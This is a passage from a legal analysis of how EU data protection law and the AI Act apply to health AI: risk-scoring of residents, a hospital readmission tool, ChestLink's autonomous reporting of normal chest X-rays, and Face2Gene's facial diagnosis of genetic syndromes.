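Regulators have differed on how specific that law must be. Sweden's IMY accepted a general statutory duty to "develop quality" as a basis for training an AI model. Italian health legislation has long given local authorities the task of preventing illness, and by IMY's technology-neutral method that general duty could cover a risk score. The Garante required a far more specific law. The difference is partly due to Article 2-sexies of the Italian code, which sets out what a provision must contain, and partly to the facts. IMY's case involved the hospitals' own patients and readmissions, which hospitals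 already had to track. Few healthy residents of Friuli Venezia Giulia would have expected a general duty of prevention to mean that software was scoring their risk.

The Garante also pointed out that the legislator had dealt with prediction by giving the power to the ministry. But that power concerns the needs of the population as a whole, and regulating national forecasting does not necessarily forbid a local doctor to identify patients at risk.

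The Italian regulator's broader statement, that prediction is separate from standard care and always needs consent, is the hardest part to defend. A year after the fines, the Court of Justice held in ZQ that the care exception contains only the conditions it expressly states. None of those conditions excludes profiling. Mammography software also gives each woman a risk score. If prediction were always separate from care, every woman in a screening programme would have to consent to the score, and radiologists would have to read the images without it for any woman who refused. Van Quathem warned that the regulator's restrictive reading could affect a wide range of AI tools in health care if other countries confirmed it.

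The Garante might answer that it was only applying the word "necessary", which it does read strictly. In *I trattamenti di dati personali per finalità di cura* (Cecamore, 2025), slides by a member of the Garante's own health department, the test is whether a disclosure was "essential" to a purpose explicitly connected with care. A lung specialist failed it by emailing a patient's report to the company that was to supply the patient's breathing machine, because the patient already knew which company to contact and could buy the machine himself. A court in Prato accepted, for the sake of argument, that the company needed some data to adjust the machine sooner, but still found that the whole report was too much. Because this test depends on the facts of each disclosure, it gives a regulator good reason to ask whether the Covid-19 algorithm needed every diagnosis it read, but not to place all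 prediction outside care. Cecamore opens the slides by asking whether "care" should be read narrowly or should include ancillary processing, so the question was evidently still open inside the Garante in September 2025.

The fines were justified because the authorities had neither a sufficiently clear law nor consent, and had told nobody. Justifying them did not require the claim that risk prediction can never be preventive medicine, and other regulators have little reason to adopt that claim.

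### Patients already in hospital: Helse Bergen

Helse Bergen, the public health trust that runs Bergen's main hospital, brought a prediction tool to the sandbox of the Norwegian regulator, Datatilsynet, which published its account of the project in September 2023. The tool identifies patients at risk of returning to hospital soon, so that staff can improve the follow-up of vulnerable patients. It makes much the same forecast as the model that Region Halland and Sahlgrenska wanted to train together, but applying such a model to patients on a hospital's wards raises a different legal question.

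| | Covid-19 lists in Friuli Venezia Giulia | Readmission tool at Helse Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a score | Residents, whether ill or well | Patients already in hospital |
| Is anyone treating them at the time? | Often not | Yes |
| Who has a reason to see the score | Those organising care for high-risk residents | The staff treating the patient |
| What can follow from it | Different care if infected and, by Van Quathem's account, priority on waiting lists | Closer follow-up of that patient |

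An existing care relationship resolves several questions under Article 9. The hospital has a statutory duty to treat the patient, and treatment includes planning what happens after discharge. A professional bound by secrecy is already responsible for the record. Patients also expect their doctors to consider whether they might soon be readmitted, so using their data for this purpose is foreseeable even if the software is new. The hospital must still inform patients and assess the risks, but the use fits the ordinary meaning of "care".

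A care relationship cannot be the whole test, though, because breast screening also reaches women whom nobody is treating. Screening differs from the Covid-19 algorithm in what the health service does before the first contact. A screening office needs little more than a woman's name, age and address to send an invitation, which she can ignore. The algorithm had already processed people's medical histories before anyone contacted them, and they could not refuse the processing.

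The number of people who see a score matters for both secrecy and necessity. A readmission score can stay in the record the ward already uses, but a regional list is a new document that names everyone with a serious condition, and it is useful only if people outside the team that collected the data see it. The Garante did not accuse the three authorities of leaking data, but such a list is an obvious target.

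Closer follow-up and a place in a queue are harder to separate in their consequences than the table implies. A hospital with two discharge nurses and thirty high-risk patients will use the readmission score to decide who gets a nurse, and a patient whose risk the model underestimates will miss that care without knowing it. A readmission tool therefore needs the same checks for accuracy and bias as a waiting list, even though its legal basis is stronger.

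If Helse Bergen ran its model over everyone it had discharged in the past five years, most of those people would no longer be its patients in practice, and its case would be closer to the Italian one. An Italian family doctor who scored only the patients on her own list, and called in those at risk, would be closer to the Norwegian case. Taken literally, the Garante's formula would still treat both tools as profiling that requires consent, which is another reason to prefer a test based on the purpose, the care relationship and the law behind the processing.

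### Italian rules since the fines

In October 2023 the Garante published ten principles for the use of AI in national health services, which focus on legislation. Van Quathem, Somaini and Jerman report that a health service may rely on the substantial public interest exception only where EU law or specific provisions of national law support it, and that the principles restrict profiling and automated decisions on that ground. Relying on legislation is more workable for a public health service than obtaining the consent that the Garante had required of the three authorities, because a statute can cover a whole population and consent hardly ever will.

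The principles also address the mistakes of 2022. A national AI system that processes health data systematically and on a large scale must have an impact assessment, carried out centrally, according to Sanità Digitale's *Garante Privacy, disponibile il decalogo sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale*. The Garante illustrated the risk of discrimination with a US system that estimated how ill people were from past spending on their health care. Health services had spent less on Black patients, so the system gave them lower risk scores than white patients who were just as ill. An Italian stratification program could repeat the error with any group that sees doctors less often, such as recent immigrants or people in mountain villages.

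A programme to test children for type 1 diabetes and coeliac disease shows what the Garante accepts when the government does the legal work first. It covers all children in Italy and looks for antibodies in those who may have no symptoms, so it is prevention on a larger scale than the Covid-19 lists. In 2025 the Garante reviewed three drafts of the ministerial decree that governs the programme. According to Garante Privacy, the January draft referred to several exceptions in Article 9(2), including the care exception and substantial public interest. The decree assigns each body a role as controller or processor. Only the clinical reference centres, the prevention departments and, for their own patients, participating paediatricians may see data that identify a child. An early version asked for consent to process genetic data in the coeliac test, but the ministry removed that request once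 it was clear that the tests involved no genetic data.

The blood test differs from Friuli Venezia Giulia's Covid-19 algorithm partly in method, because it measures a child instead of drawing inferences from old records. But the Garante did not treat population-wide prevention as outside care. It asked for a rule that named the bodies involved and limited access.

Articles 7 and 8 of Italy's general statute on AI, Law 132 of 23 September 2025, matter most here. Article 7 allows the use of AI to support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but leaves the decision to doctors. It also bars AI systems from restricting access to health care on discriminatory grounds and gives patients a right to know that a provider is using AI. Article 8 covers development. It classifies data processing by public and non-profit bodies for research into medical AI as serving a substantial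 public interest, and lets them reuse data without direct identifiers for such research without new consent. They must still inform the public and notify the Garante before they start.

If the three authorities had wanted to build a Covid-19 risk model, Article 8 would have helped with the research, but it doesn't permit running the finished model on named residents. Article 7 supports the use of AI in prevention in general terms, but doesn't specify the types of data, operations and safeguards, as Article 2-sexies requires. A health authority that repeated the exercise today would have to inform residents under two laws instead of one, and would still need a specific legal provision or their consent.

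The state's own project has the same gap. An amendment to a 2012 decree makes AGENAS, the national agency for regional health services, responsible for a national AI platform. The agency has been discussing with the ministry and the Garante how AI could support family doctors and other primary care. In its report on 2025, the Garante noted that the government had not yet adopted the implementing rules that Article 2-sexies requires. During an inquiry into a public tender for AI services, it also restated three principles from a 2019 judgment of the Council of State, the highest administrative court. People are entitled to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic, an algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision, and it must not discriminate.

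## X-ray reports with no radiologist: ChestLink and the limit on automated decisions

Italy's planned AI platform would support doctors, but ChestLink, a program that reads chest X-rays, issues the report itself when it finds nothing wrong. No radiologist opens the image. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions like this one throughout the EU, and Article 9's care exception does not lift that restriction.

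### How the software clears a scan

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained a CE mark for ChestLink in 2022, which allows it to sell the product across the European Economic Area. The certificate is for Class IIb, the second-highest risk class for medical devices, which requires an independent assessment. According to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, no regulator had previously approved an imaging application that makes a diagnosis on its own.

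ChestLink never declares a patient ill without a radiologist. It identifies adult X-rays that are normal with high confidence and reports them as normal. It leaves all the others to radiologists, including many healthy scans on which its result was less clear.

The threshold between the two groups determines how much work the software saves and how much disease it misses. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, an article on a radiology news site, gives figures for one AI tool at three settings. The strictest setting cleared 24.5% of unremarkable scans and missed 0.1% of remarkable ones. The middle setting cleared 47.1% and missed 1%, and the loosest cleared 52.7% and missed 2%. In a hospital with 5,000 unremarkable and 5,000 remarkable scans, the loosest setting would spare radiologists 280 more unremarkable scans than the middle one, but it would also miss 50 more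 remarkable ones.

### What ChestLink misses

Three studies compared ChestLink with radiologists' reports on past scans.

| | Oulu, Finland | Copenhagen region | Birmingham, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Primary care | Emergency, inpatient and outpatient | Inpatient and outpatient |
| Scans | 9,579 | 1,529 | 82,761 |
| Normal scans that the software cleared | 36.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% |
| The same scans as a share of all scans | 17.7% | 7.8% | 11.9% |
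| Scans cleared despite a finding | 9 | 10, one of them critical | 426 disagreements, 15 of them clinically significant |

The Finnish figures come from Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*. One co-author works for Oxipit. The software cleared 156 scans on which the original radiologist had noted something. Two radiologists looked again and dismissed 147 of these findings as unimportant, such as healed rib fractures. The nine real misses were four slightly enlarged hearts, four slightly dense areas of lung and one small collection of fluid.

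Those numbers are reassuring, but the software analysed only frontal images, and the radiologists counted findings visible only from the side as insignificant. The study also had no CT scans or follow-up, so a tumour that both the software and the original radiologist missed would have counted as a correct result.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues had three specialists label the Danish scans. The software, which AuntMinnie identified as ChestLink, missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal scans, while the hospitals' own reports had missed 299 of 1,078. The software achieved this higher sensitivity by also passing most of the healthy scans to doctors.

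For a patient with a normal report, the share of such reports that are wrong is more useful than sensitivity. In Oulu, ChestLink cleared 1,701 scans, and nine had a significant finding, or about one in 190. In Denmark it cleared 130, and ten had some abnormality, or one in 13. Some of the ten may have been trivial, since the Danish specialists counted even unremarkable findings as abnormal. But the Danish patients were also more often ill, and at any given threshold, a larger share of normal reports are wrong among sicker patients. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its error rate will match the one in another hospital's study.

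The severity of errors matters as well as their number. In the study with three thresholds, radiologists made fewer critical misses than the AI tool when the two were about equally sensitive. Plesner thought this was because radiologists take the patient's circumstances into account.

### Where hospitals use it

Oxipit introduces ChestLink in stages. The company first analyses the hospital's past scans to estimate how many the software could clear. Radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff then check the software's reports during a supervised period. The software reports alone only after this period.

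Many customers have stopped before the last stage. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays and found it could report 15–20% of them as normal, according to Oxipit, but a physician still has to validate the results. Vestre Viken, a Norwegian health trust, began a pilot in June 2025 in which ChestLink drafts normal reports for radiologists. The trust's project leader described use without a radiologist's review as a future goal (Oxipit, 2025). A hospital in Cyprus has chosen what Oxipit calls semi-autonomous reporting.

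There is less evidence of fully autonomous use. Oxipit describes one clinic that uses autonomous reporting for healthy chest X-rays. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reported that a polyclinic in Kaunas was using the software in check-ups for employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, so that healthy patients could go home quickly. Such check-ups suit the software because few of the people examined are ill. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives the reported prevalence of disease in chest X-rays as between 1% and 20%.

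Suppliers expect the market to grow. Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit on 15 April 2026 (Sectra, 2026). Its product listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, offers normal reports "signed off automatically, without a radiologist read". In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained a Class IIb certificate for software that clears normal mammograms in screening programmes, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The largest study behind it, with 463,094 women, tested software that supported radiologists rather than replacing them.

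A CE mark shows that a device meets the EU's safety and performance rules, but it does not give a hospital permission under the GDPR to let the device make decisions about patients.

### Article 22 step by step

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. A hospital can work through the article in four steps:

1. **Is there a decision with serious consequences?** It must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.
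2. **Does it rest solely on automated processing?** It does if no person is meaningfully involved. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of an AI system that decides alone whether a Covid-19 patient can leave hospital. If the system only advises the doctors who decide, Article 22 does not apply.
3. **Does one of the three gateways in Article 22(2) apply?** The decision must be necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, or EU or national law must authorise it and provide safeguards, or the person must have given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent gateways, the controller must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.
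4. **Does the decision rest on special categories of data?** If so, Article 22(4) prohibits it even if a gateway applies, unless the controller has explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a) or can rely on substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g). It must also have suitable safeguards in place.

Article 22(4) lists two of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2), and those for care, public health and scientific research are not among them. A hospital can still use the care exception to run ChestLink on a scan and show the result to a radiologist, but it cannot use that exception to let the result stand as the decision.

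A private clinic's contract with a patient may satisfy Article 22(2), but the scan is health data, so the clinic still needs her explicit consent or a law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

In its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice interpreted Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. A hospital in the EU must therefore have a legal ground before the software reports on anyone, and letting patients opt out is not enough. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) instead describes Article 22 as a right to opt out, and proposes that British hospitals label AI reports and let patients refuse them.

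### Consent or a statute

A hospital that relies on consent has to ask every patient before the software analyses their scan, because nobody knows in advance which scans it will clear. The hospital cannot get consent from an unconscious patient in the emergency department.

Consent must also be free, and whether it is depends on what happens to patients who refuse. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. If an EU hospital with a similar backlog offered an automated result in minutes or a radiologist's in a month, a worried patient would hardly have a free choice. The hospital would have to provide a radiologist's report within a reasonable time to patients who refuse the automated one, and the staff needed for that would reduce the saving from automation.

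Perhaps few patients would consent anyway. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. If only 5% of patients consented and the software cleared 17.7% of their scans, as in Oulu, radiologists would have less than 1% fewer chest X-rays to read. People may answer differently if offered a quick result, but a hospital should find out before buying the software.

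A statute could cover everyone if it authorised automated reports and contained safeguards, such as a right to a radiologist's reading. A general duty to provide health care does neither. Screening programmes are the most likely place for such a law, since they already have their own legislation and a shortage of readers to justify the change. Italy's 2025 statute on AI instead leaves medical decisions to doctors.

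### Is a "normal" report a decision?

A hospital could argue that Article 22 does not apply because the report is only information for the family doctor, who ordered the X-ray, examines the patient and decides what to do next. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if her X-ray is normal.

The SCHUFA judgment makes that argument difficult. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks scores showing how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked for details of her score. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score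 was too low.

The Court interpreted "decision" broadly to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted, the agency could have avoided Article 22 by leaving the last formal step to the bank, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

In medicine, the question is how much the family doctor relies on the report. She usually cannot read an X-ray as well as a radiologist, so she will nearly always accept the report's finding on whether the lungs look normal. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* likewise describes the AI as producing "a final diagnosis on its own", on which later treatment decisions rest. A supplier that advertises this will struggle to argue in court that its software only informs the doctor's decision.

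A normal report can have significant effects on a patient even though it neither refuses her anything nor exposes her to treatment. It often ends the search for a cause, so a patient with early pneumonia or a tumour may go home untreated. Most normal reports are correct, but the law has to classify the practice before anyone knows which ones are wrong, so the harmlessness of the correct ones cannot settle whether the effects are significant. Meszaros and colleagues consider that decisions in health care meet the condition of significant effects, and Nash and colleagues count a clinical diagnosis among the decisions that do.

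The case for applying Article 22 is strongest in a check-up like those in Kaunas, if the result determines whether someone may drive or take a job abroad and no doctor examines them for symptoms. It is weakest where the software clears a routine X-ray and a hospital doctor who knows the patient looks at the image before discharging her, since that doctor may provide the missing human involvement. In cases between these, a hospital that sends out normal reports with no radiologist should assume that Article 22 applies. This is an inference from SCHUFA, which concerned credit, but the Court's reasoning fits medicine well.

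### A radiologist who always agrees

Most hospitals that use ChestLink keep a radiologist in the process, and the report goes out under the radiologist's name. Whether this takes the process outside Article 22 depends on what the radiologist does. The guidance that Meszaros and colleagues quote requires the review to be more than "a token gesture" and the reviewer to have "the authority and competence to change the decision". Under SCHUFA, the software's result may still count as the decision if the radiologist draws strongly on it.

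A high rate of agreement does not prove this. If 99% of the scans that ChestLink clears really are normal, a careful radiologist will agree with it 99% of the time. The radiologist can open the image and check, whereas a bank that follows a score cannot independently check whether the customer will repay.

The studies of past scans give a rough benchmark for how often radiologists disagree with the software. In Oulu, radiologists working without ChestLink had noted something on 156 of the 1,701 scans it later cleared, or about 9%. In Birmingham, clinicians' reports conflicted with the software in about 4% of cleared cases. Most of these findings were unimportant, and a radiologist who knows the software's result may reasonably leave them out. But if a department signs thousands of cleared scans without any corrections, its radiologists are probably not reading them independently.

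Working time is better evidence of a radiologist's involvement. Before Leiden's radiologists and residents used the software, they spent three to four minutes on a chest X-ray. If the log shows that a radiologist opened each cleared scan for a minute, the involvement may well be real. If it shows fifty reports signed with one click, the decisions are automated despite the doctor's signature. A hospital can also mix a few scans known to be abnormal into the cleared ones and count how many the radiologists catch.

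Meaningful review takes up time the hospital wanted to save. Leiden is exploring a cheaper option, with radiographers or physician assistants doing a preliminary check of the cleared scans. Their check counts as meaningful review under Article 22 only if they are trained to recognise a missed finding and are allowed to change the result or call a radiologist.

| What happens to a scan that the software finds normal | Is the report solely automated? | What the hospital can rely on |
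|---|---|---|
| A radiologist reads it and approves or corrects the draft | No | The care exception |
| A radiologist signs the report without opening the image | Very probably | Explicit consent or a specific law |
| The software reports, and a radiologist checks a random sample months later | Yes | Explicit consent or a specific law |
| The software reports, and a treating doctor who can read X-rays checks the image before deciding | Probably not | The care exception, if the doctor's check is real |

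### Who answers for a scan that nobody has seen?

Article 9(3), the secrecy condition, raises a different question from Article 22. If ChestLink clears a scan that no doctor opens, does the head of radiology's responsibility for the system satisfy the condition?

The wording suggests that the condition is met, since it also allows processing "under the responsibility of" a professional. The condition's purpose supports this reading, because secrecy protects patients from disclosure and fewer people see a scan when only software analyses it. Whether the diagnosis is right is a matter for medical law, device law and Article 22.

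The responsibility must be real, however. Nash and colleagues point out that there is no established framework for deciding who is accountable when AI makes an error. The instructions for radiology software typically make the health professional responsible for every resulting decision, which is hard to apply to a decision that no professional took. A hospital should therefore name a radiologist who can:

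- set the threshold, or refuse a change that the supplier proposes;
- see which scans the software has cleared, for which ChestLink provides a page with daily summaries;
- have colleagues read a random sample of them, as Nash and colleagues suggest;
- return the department to full radiologist reading without asking the purchasing office.

Vara says its software does part of this automatically by monitoring each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rates, and returning the site to full radiologist reading when they leave defined limits. This is a useful safeguard, but the hospital's own professional must also be able to stop automated reading, because under Article 9(3) a supplier's monitoring system cannot replace a person bound by professional secrecy.

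The stages before autonomous use need their own justification. During the supervised period, Oxipit's medical staff may see identifiable scans, so the hospital must check that they are bound by a suitable duty of secrecy. Oxipit says the initial analysis of past scans can cover "a couple of years worth" of X-rays and reports. At Leiden, which takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, two years would mean about 46,000 scans of patients who gain nothing from the analysis.

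A few thousand scans would be enough to estimate how many the software can clear, but not to measure its errors. At the rates found in Oulu, 5,000 scans would produce about five misses, too few for a reliable estimate, while 46,000 would produce about 43. A hospital can therefore justify a large audit if it checks the cleared scans for misses, but it should use far fewer scans if it only wants a sales forecast. Checking for misses is arguably part of managing the hospital's own service, but the hospital must tell its patients about it, which the Royal Free had not adequately done.

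### What a patient may ask

A patient who receives an automated report can ask how the software reached it. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

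The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Handing over the algorithm or a technical description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. The Court suggested that it may help to show how different data would have changed the outcome. If the controller believes that an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the controller's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

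An automated decision is easier to explain for a credit score than for an X-ray. A lender can tell a customer that a higher income would have changed the result, but knowing which pixels would have changed it wouldn't help a patient. ChestLink can mark suspicious areas on the scans it sends to a radiologist, but it has nothing to mark on the scans it clears. A useful explanation would cover which image the software analysed, which kinds of abnormality it looks for, how far the scan was from the threshold, and how often cleared scans at that hospital turn out to be abnormal. The hospital's contract with the supplier should require the supplier to provide this information, because patients will ask the hospital for it.

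The patient also has to know that software wrote the report. Articles 13 and 14 require the hospital to tell her, without being asked, about automated decisions covered by Article 22. Leiden, whose patients will be able to see their AI results online, recognises that it must clearly mark which results came from AI and where a person intervened.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties for high-risk AI systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment, such as ChestLink. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too readily, override their results and stop them. Hospitals must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority.

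Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a person to check every result. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. In its account of the Leiden project, Oxipit attributes the rule that a physician must validate each result to both Dutch medical law and the AI Act, but the attribution to the AI Act is doubtful. A national rule can be stricter than the Act. In the UK, which is outside the EU, medical radiation regulations require a human to sign off each report, so autonomous reporting is illegal there, according to Nash and colleagues.

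The AI Act leaves the GDPR's requirements in place, so a system can satisfy the AI Act and still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Vara presents its monitoring as the human oversight that the AI Act requires, and it may be right, since Article 14 of that Act concerns supervision of the system as a whole. But Article 22 concerns the decision about each patient's report, and monitoring a site's cancer detection rate does not involve a person in that decision.

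The oversight duty also will not apply until 2 August 2028, because the AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The Next Web therefore called Vara "early rather than compliant". Systems already on the market by that date will generally come under these duties only if their design changes significantly.

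The duty may also change before it applies. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's medical device rules that would move devices to a different part of the AI Act's annex. The high-risk duties would then no longer apply to them directly, and the Commission could write comparable requirements into device law. The existing rules were still in force in September 2026 and will remain so unless Parliament and the Council adopt the change. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, although the pending GDPR reform may reword it. A hospital that switches off the radiologist's review today therefore cannot wait until 2028 to find a legal ground.

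## Diagnosis from a face: Face2Gene and the definition of biometric data

The chest X-rays that ChestLink reads are clearly health data. A photograph of a face is harder to classify because it can be used both to identify a person and to diagnose a disease, and Article 9 treats these uses differently. Face2Gene, an app that suggests rare genetic syndromes from a patient's photograph, is a good test of the distinction. The same rules apply to software that analyses voices, gaits or eyes, and to hospitals that use a patient's face or fingerprint to verify identity.

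### From a photograph to a list of syndromes

About 40% of rare diseases involve facial abnormalities, and patients wait four to five years for a diagnosis on average, according to *Workflow analysis and evaluation of a next-generation phenotyping tool* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2025). Many syndromes are so rare that a doctor may never have seen a case. FDNA, a company then based in Boston, has offered Face2Gene free to health professionals since 2014, according to The Scientist's *AI App Identifies Rare Genetic Disorders from Photos of Patient Faces*. The doctor uploads a frontal photograph, and the app returns 30 syndromes, ranked by how closely the face resembles each.

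Face2Gene's best-known algorithm is DeepGestalt. Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGestalt*, described how it turns a photograph into a ranking:

1. It finds the face, marks 130 points on it and uses them to straighten the image.
2. It cuts out several regions, such as the eyes, the nose and the lower half of the face, and shrinks each to 100 × 100 grey pixels.
3. A separate neural network analyses each region and gives every syndrome a score.
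4. The software averages the scores across the regions and sorts the syndromes from highest to lowest.

There are too few photographs of people with rare diseases to train such networks from scratch. Gurovich and colleagues, several of whom worked for FDNA, therefore first trained them to recognise people, using 494,414 photographs of 10,575 individuals, and then retrained them to tell syndromes apart.

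DeepGestalt cannot suggest a newly discovered syndrome until its developers have collected new images and retrained it, as *GestaltMML* (2023) pointed out. GestaltMatcher, a later method that Face2Gene also offers, compares the patient with individual people whose diagnosis is known. In the version that *Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2* describes, the software turns each photograph into twelve lists of 512 numbers. It measures how much two faces differ by the cosine distance between their lists, *a* and *b*:

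distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If each list had only two numbers, a patient at (3, 4) would be 0.04 away from a reference patient at (4, 3), because 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, and 1 away from another at (4, −3). The first reference patient's syndrome would therefore rank higher. A single reference photograph is enough to put a syndrome on the ranked list.

### How often the list is right

DeepGestalt became known through a 2019 study by Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues, *Identifying facial phenotypes of genetic disorders using deep learning*. They trained the software on more than 17,000 images of over 200 syndromes and tested it on 502 other images. Its first ten suggestions included the correct syndrome for 91% of the test images. The 2018 preprint reported the same figure, and also that the correct syndrome was the first suggestion for 60%.

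The test was easier than clinical use because every patient had a syndrome that the software was trained to recognize. In practice, a child with a syndrome outside the training set, or with none, may also get a list of suggested syndromes. The training set was also ethnically uneven. Of the patients whose ethnicity FDNA knew, 74% were Caucasian and fewer than 8% were African or African American, according to counts in the supplement to the 2019 paper.

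Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Evidence Aggregation for Robust Facial Phenotype Retrieval*, tested GestaltMatcher's successor on a harder task, with 710 possible disorders. It ranked the correct disorder first in 48.8% of cases for disorders the network had trained on, up from 38.5% with the earlier method of comparing photographs. For disorders it had never seen, the figure rose from 19.4% to 23.8%. These results are not directly comparable with the 60% from 2018, because there were over three times as many candidates and each disorder counted equally, however few patients had it.

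General-purpose models did much worse in *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Three open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own hardware, each listed 50 possible diagnoses. For the least represented diseases, the list included the correct diagnosis at most 1.35% of the time, compared with 8.15% for 50 diseases picked at random. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning mode and did not test the strongest commercial models. Even so, a doctor who pasted a child's photograph into a model like the three tested could hardly call the processing necessary for diagnosis.

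The case for Face2Gene is stronger. Wenderott and colleagues cite a German study that found facial analysis helped rank the results of genetic tests. The geneticists they interviewed used the app alongside those tests, and one said they would never diagnose from it alone. The doctor therefore makes the decision, and Article 22 does not apply.

### Two routes into Article 9

Article 4(14) limits biometric data to data that result from specific technical processing and "allow or confirm" someone's unique identification. In *Clocking and attendance control processing using biometric systems*, the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, reads this as covering both identification (finding out who someone is) and authentication (checking a claimed identity).

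Recital 51 adds that photographs are biometric data only when someone processes them by specific technical means that allow identification or authentication. A child's portrait in a medical file is therefore not biometric data merely because a nurse could recognise the child.

Article 9(1) restricts biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone, but it protects health data whatever the purpose. Face2Gene is used to look for a disease, so Article 9 covers the photograph, the numbers computed from it and the list of syndromes as health data. The clinic can rely on the care exception if it meets the usual conditions.

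The numbers may well be biometric data too, as Article 4(14) defines it, because the networks first learned to tell people apart and some trace of identity probably survives. Gurovich and colleagues thought that identity-related features disappeared in the networks' later layers, but researchers still take precautions against them. Hustinx and colleagues kept test patients' photographs out of the reference collection so that the software could not match a patient with an earlier picture of the same person, and the RNU4-2 study left out comparisons between siblings. Even if the numbers are biometric data, the biometric part of the prohibition would not apply, because nobody is using them to identify the child.

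Article 9's rule on biometric data would apply if FDNA or a hospital compared the numbers Face2Gene calculates from children's photographs to find children who had registered twice. The numbers are not anonymous, because someone with the software and another photograph of the child could calculate a second set and compare the two, even if, as *The Approach to a Child with Dysmorphic Features* assures readers, nobody can turn the numbers back into a recognisable photograph.

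### Does a clinic need the parents' consent?

Wenderott and colleagues interviewed 15 German geneticists at university hospitals, ten of whom used Face2Gene routinely, and found that uploading a photograph requires a separate consent form. Four described getting consent as an obstacle. One said that many colleagues avoided such projects because FDNA's servers are in the United States.

Wenderott and colleagues argue that only research, such as validating the algorithm, requires consent, and that a tool approved as a medical device would typically not need consent in accredited routine care. That fits the care exception, which does not depend on consent. But developers often label this kind of software "for research purposes only", and a clinic will struggle to show that such a tool is necessary for treatment.

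FDNA's own use of the photographs is a better reason to ask for consent. According to the 2018 preprint, the company built its training set from cases that Face2Gene's users had uploaded, and it retrained DeepGestalt periodically as the collection grew. The care exception does not cover that training. Explicit consent is the natural ground for it, and the consent form should let parents refuse the training and still have the photograph analysed. The clinic must also check that FDNA's staff are bound by a suitable duty of secrecy and that the GDPR's rules on transfers outside the EEA allow the upload.

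### Voices, walks and eyes

The same test works for other traits, because Article 4(14) covers behaviour as well as anatomy.

| Trait | Use that involves health data | Use that involves biometric identification |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Suggesting a genetic syndrome | Finding a patient's record at reception |
| Voice | Looking for signs of Parkinson's disease | Confirming that a caller is the patient |
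| Gait | Estimating the risk of a fall | Recognising a care-home resident at the exit |
| Retina | Looking for damage from diabetes | Opening a medicine cabinet for a nurse |

One recording can move from the second column to the third. If a clinic records patients' voices to monitor Parkinson's disease and later turns the recordings into voiceprints for its telephone line, it needs an exception for the voiceprints too. A camera that recognises each care-home resident and detects that one of them is walking more slowly processes biometric data and health data at the same time, and the operator has to justify both.

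### Can a chest X-ray identify a patient?

Software can use X-rays to identify people, although doctors do not take them for that purpose. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification*, used a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. The collection's publisher had removed the names and blacked out personal details.

The researchers trained a network with two identical branches. Each branch turns one X-ray into 128 numbers, and a final layer converts the differences between the two sets into a score for how likely the X-rays are to show the same person. After training the network on 800,000 pairs, they tested it on 100,000 pairs from other patients. Half of the pairs showed the same person twice.

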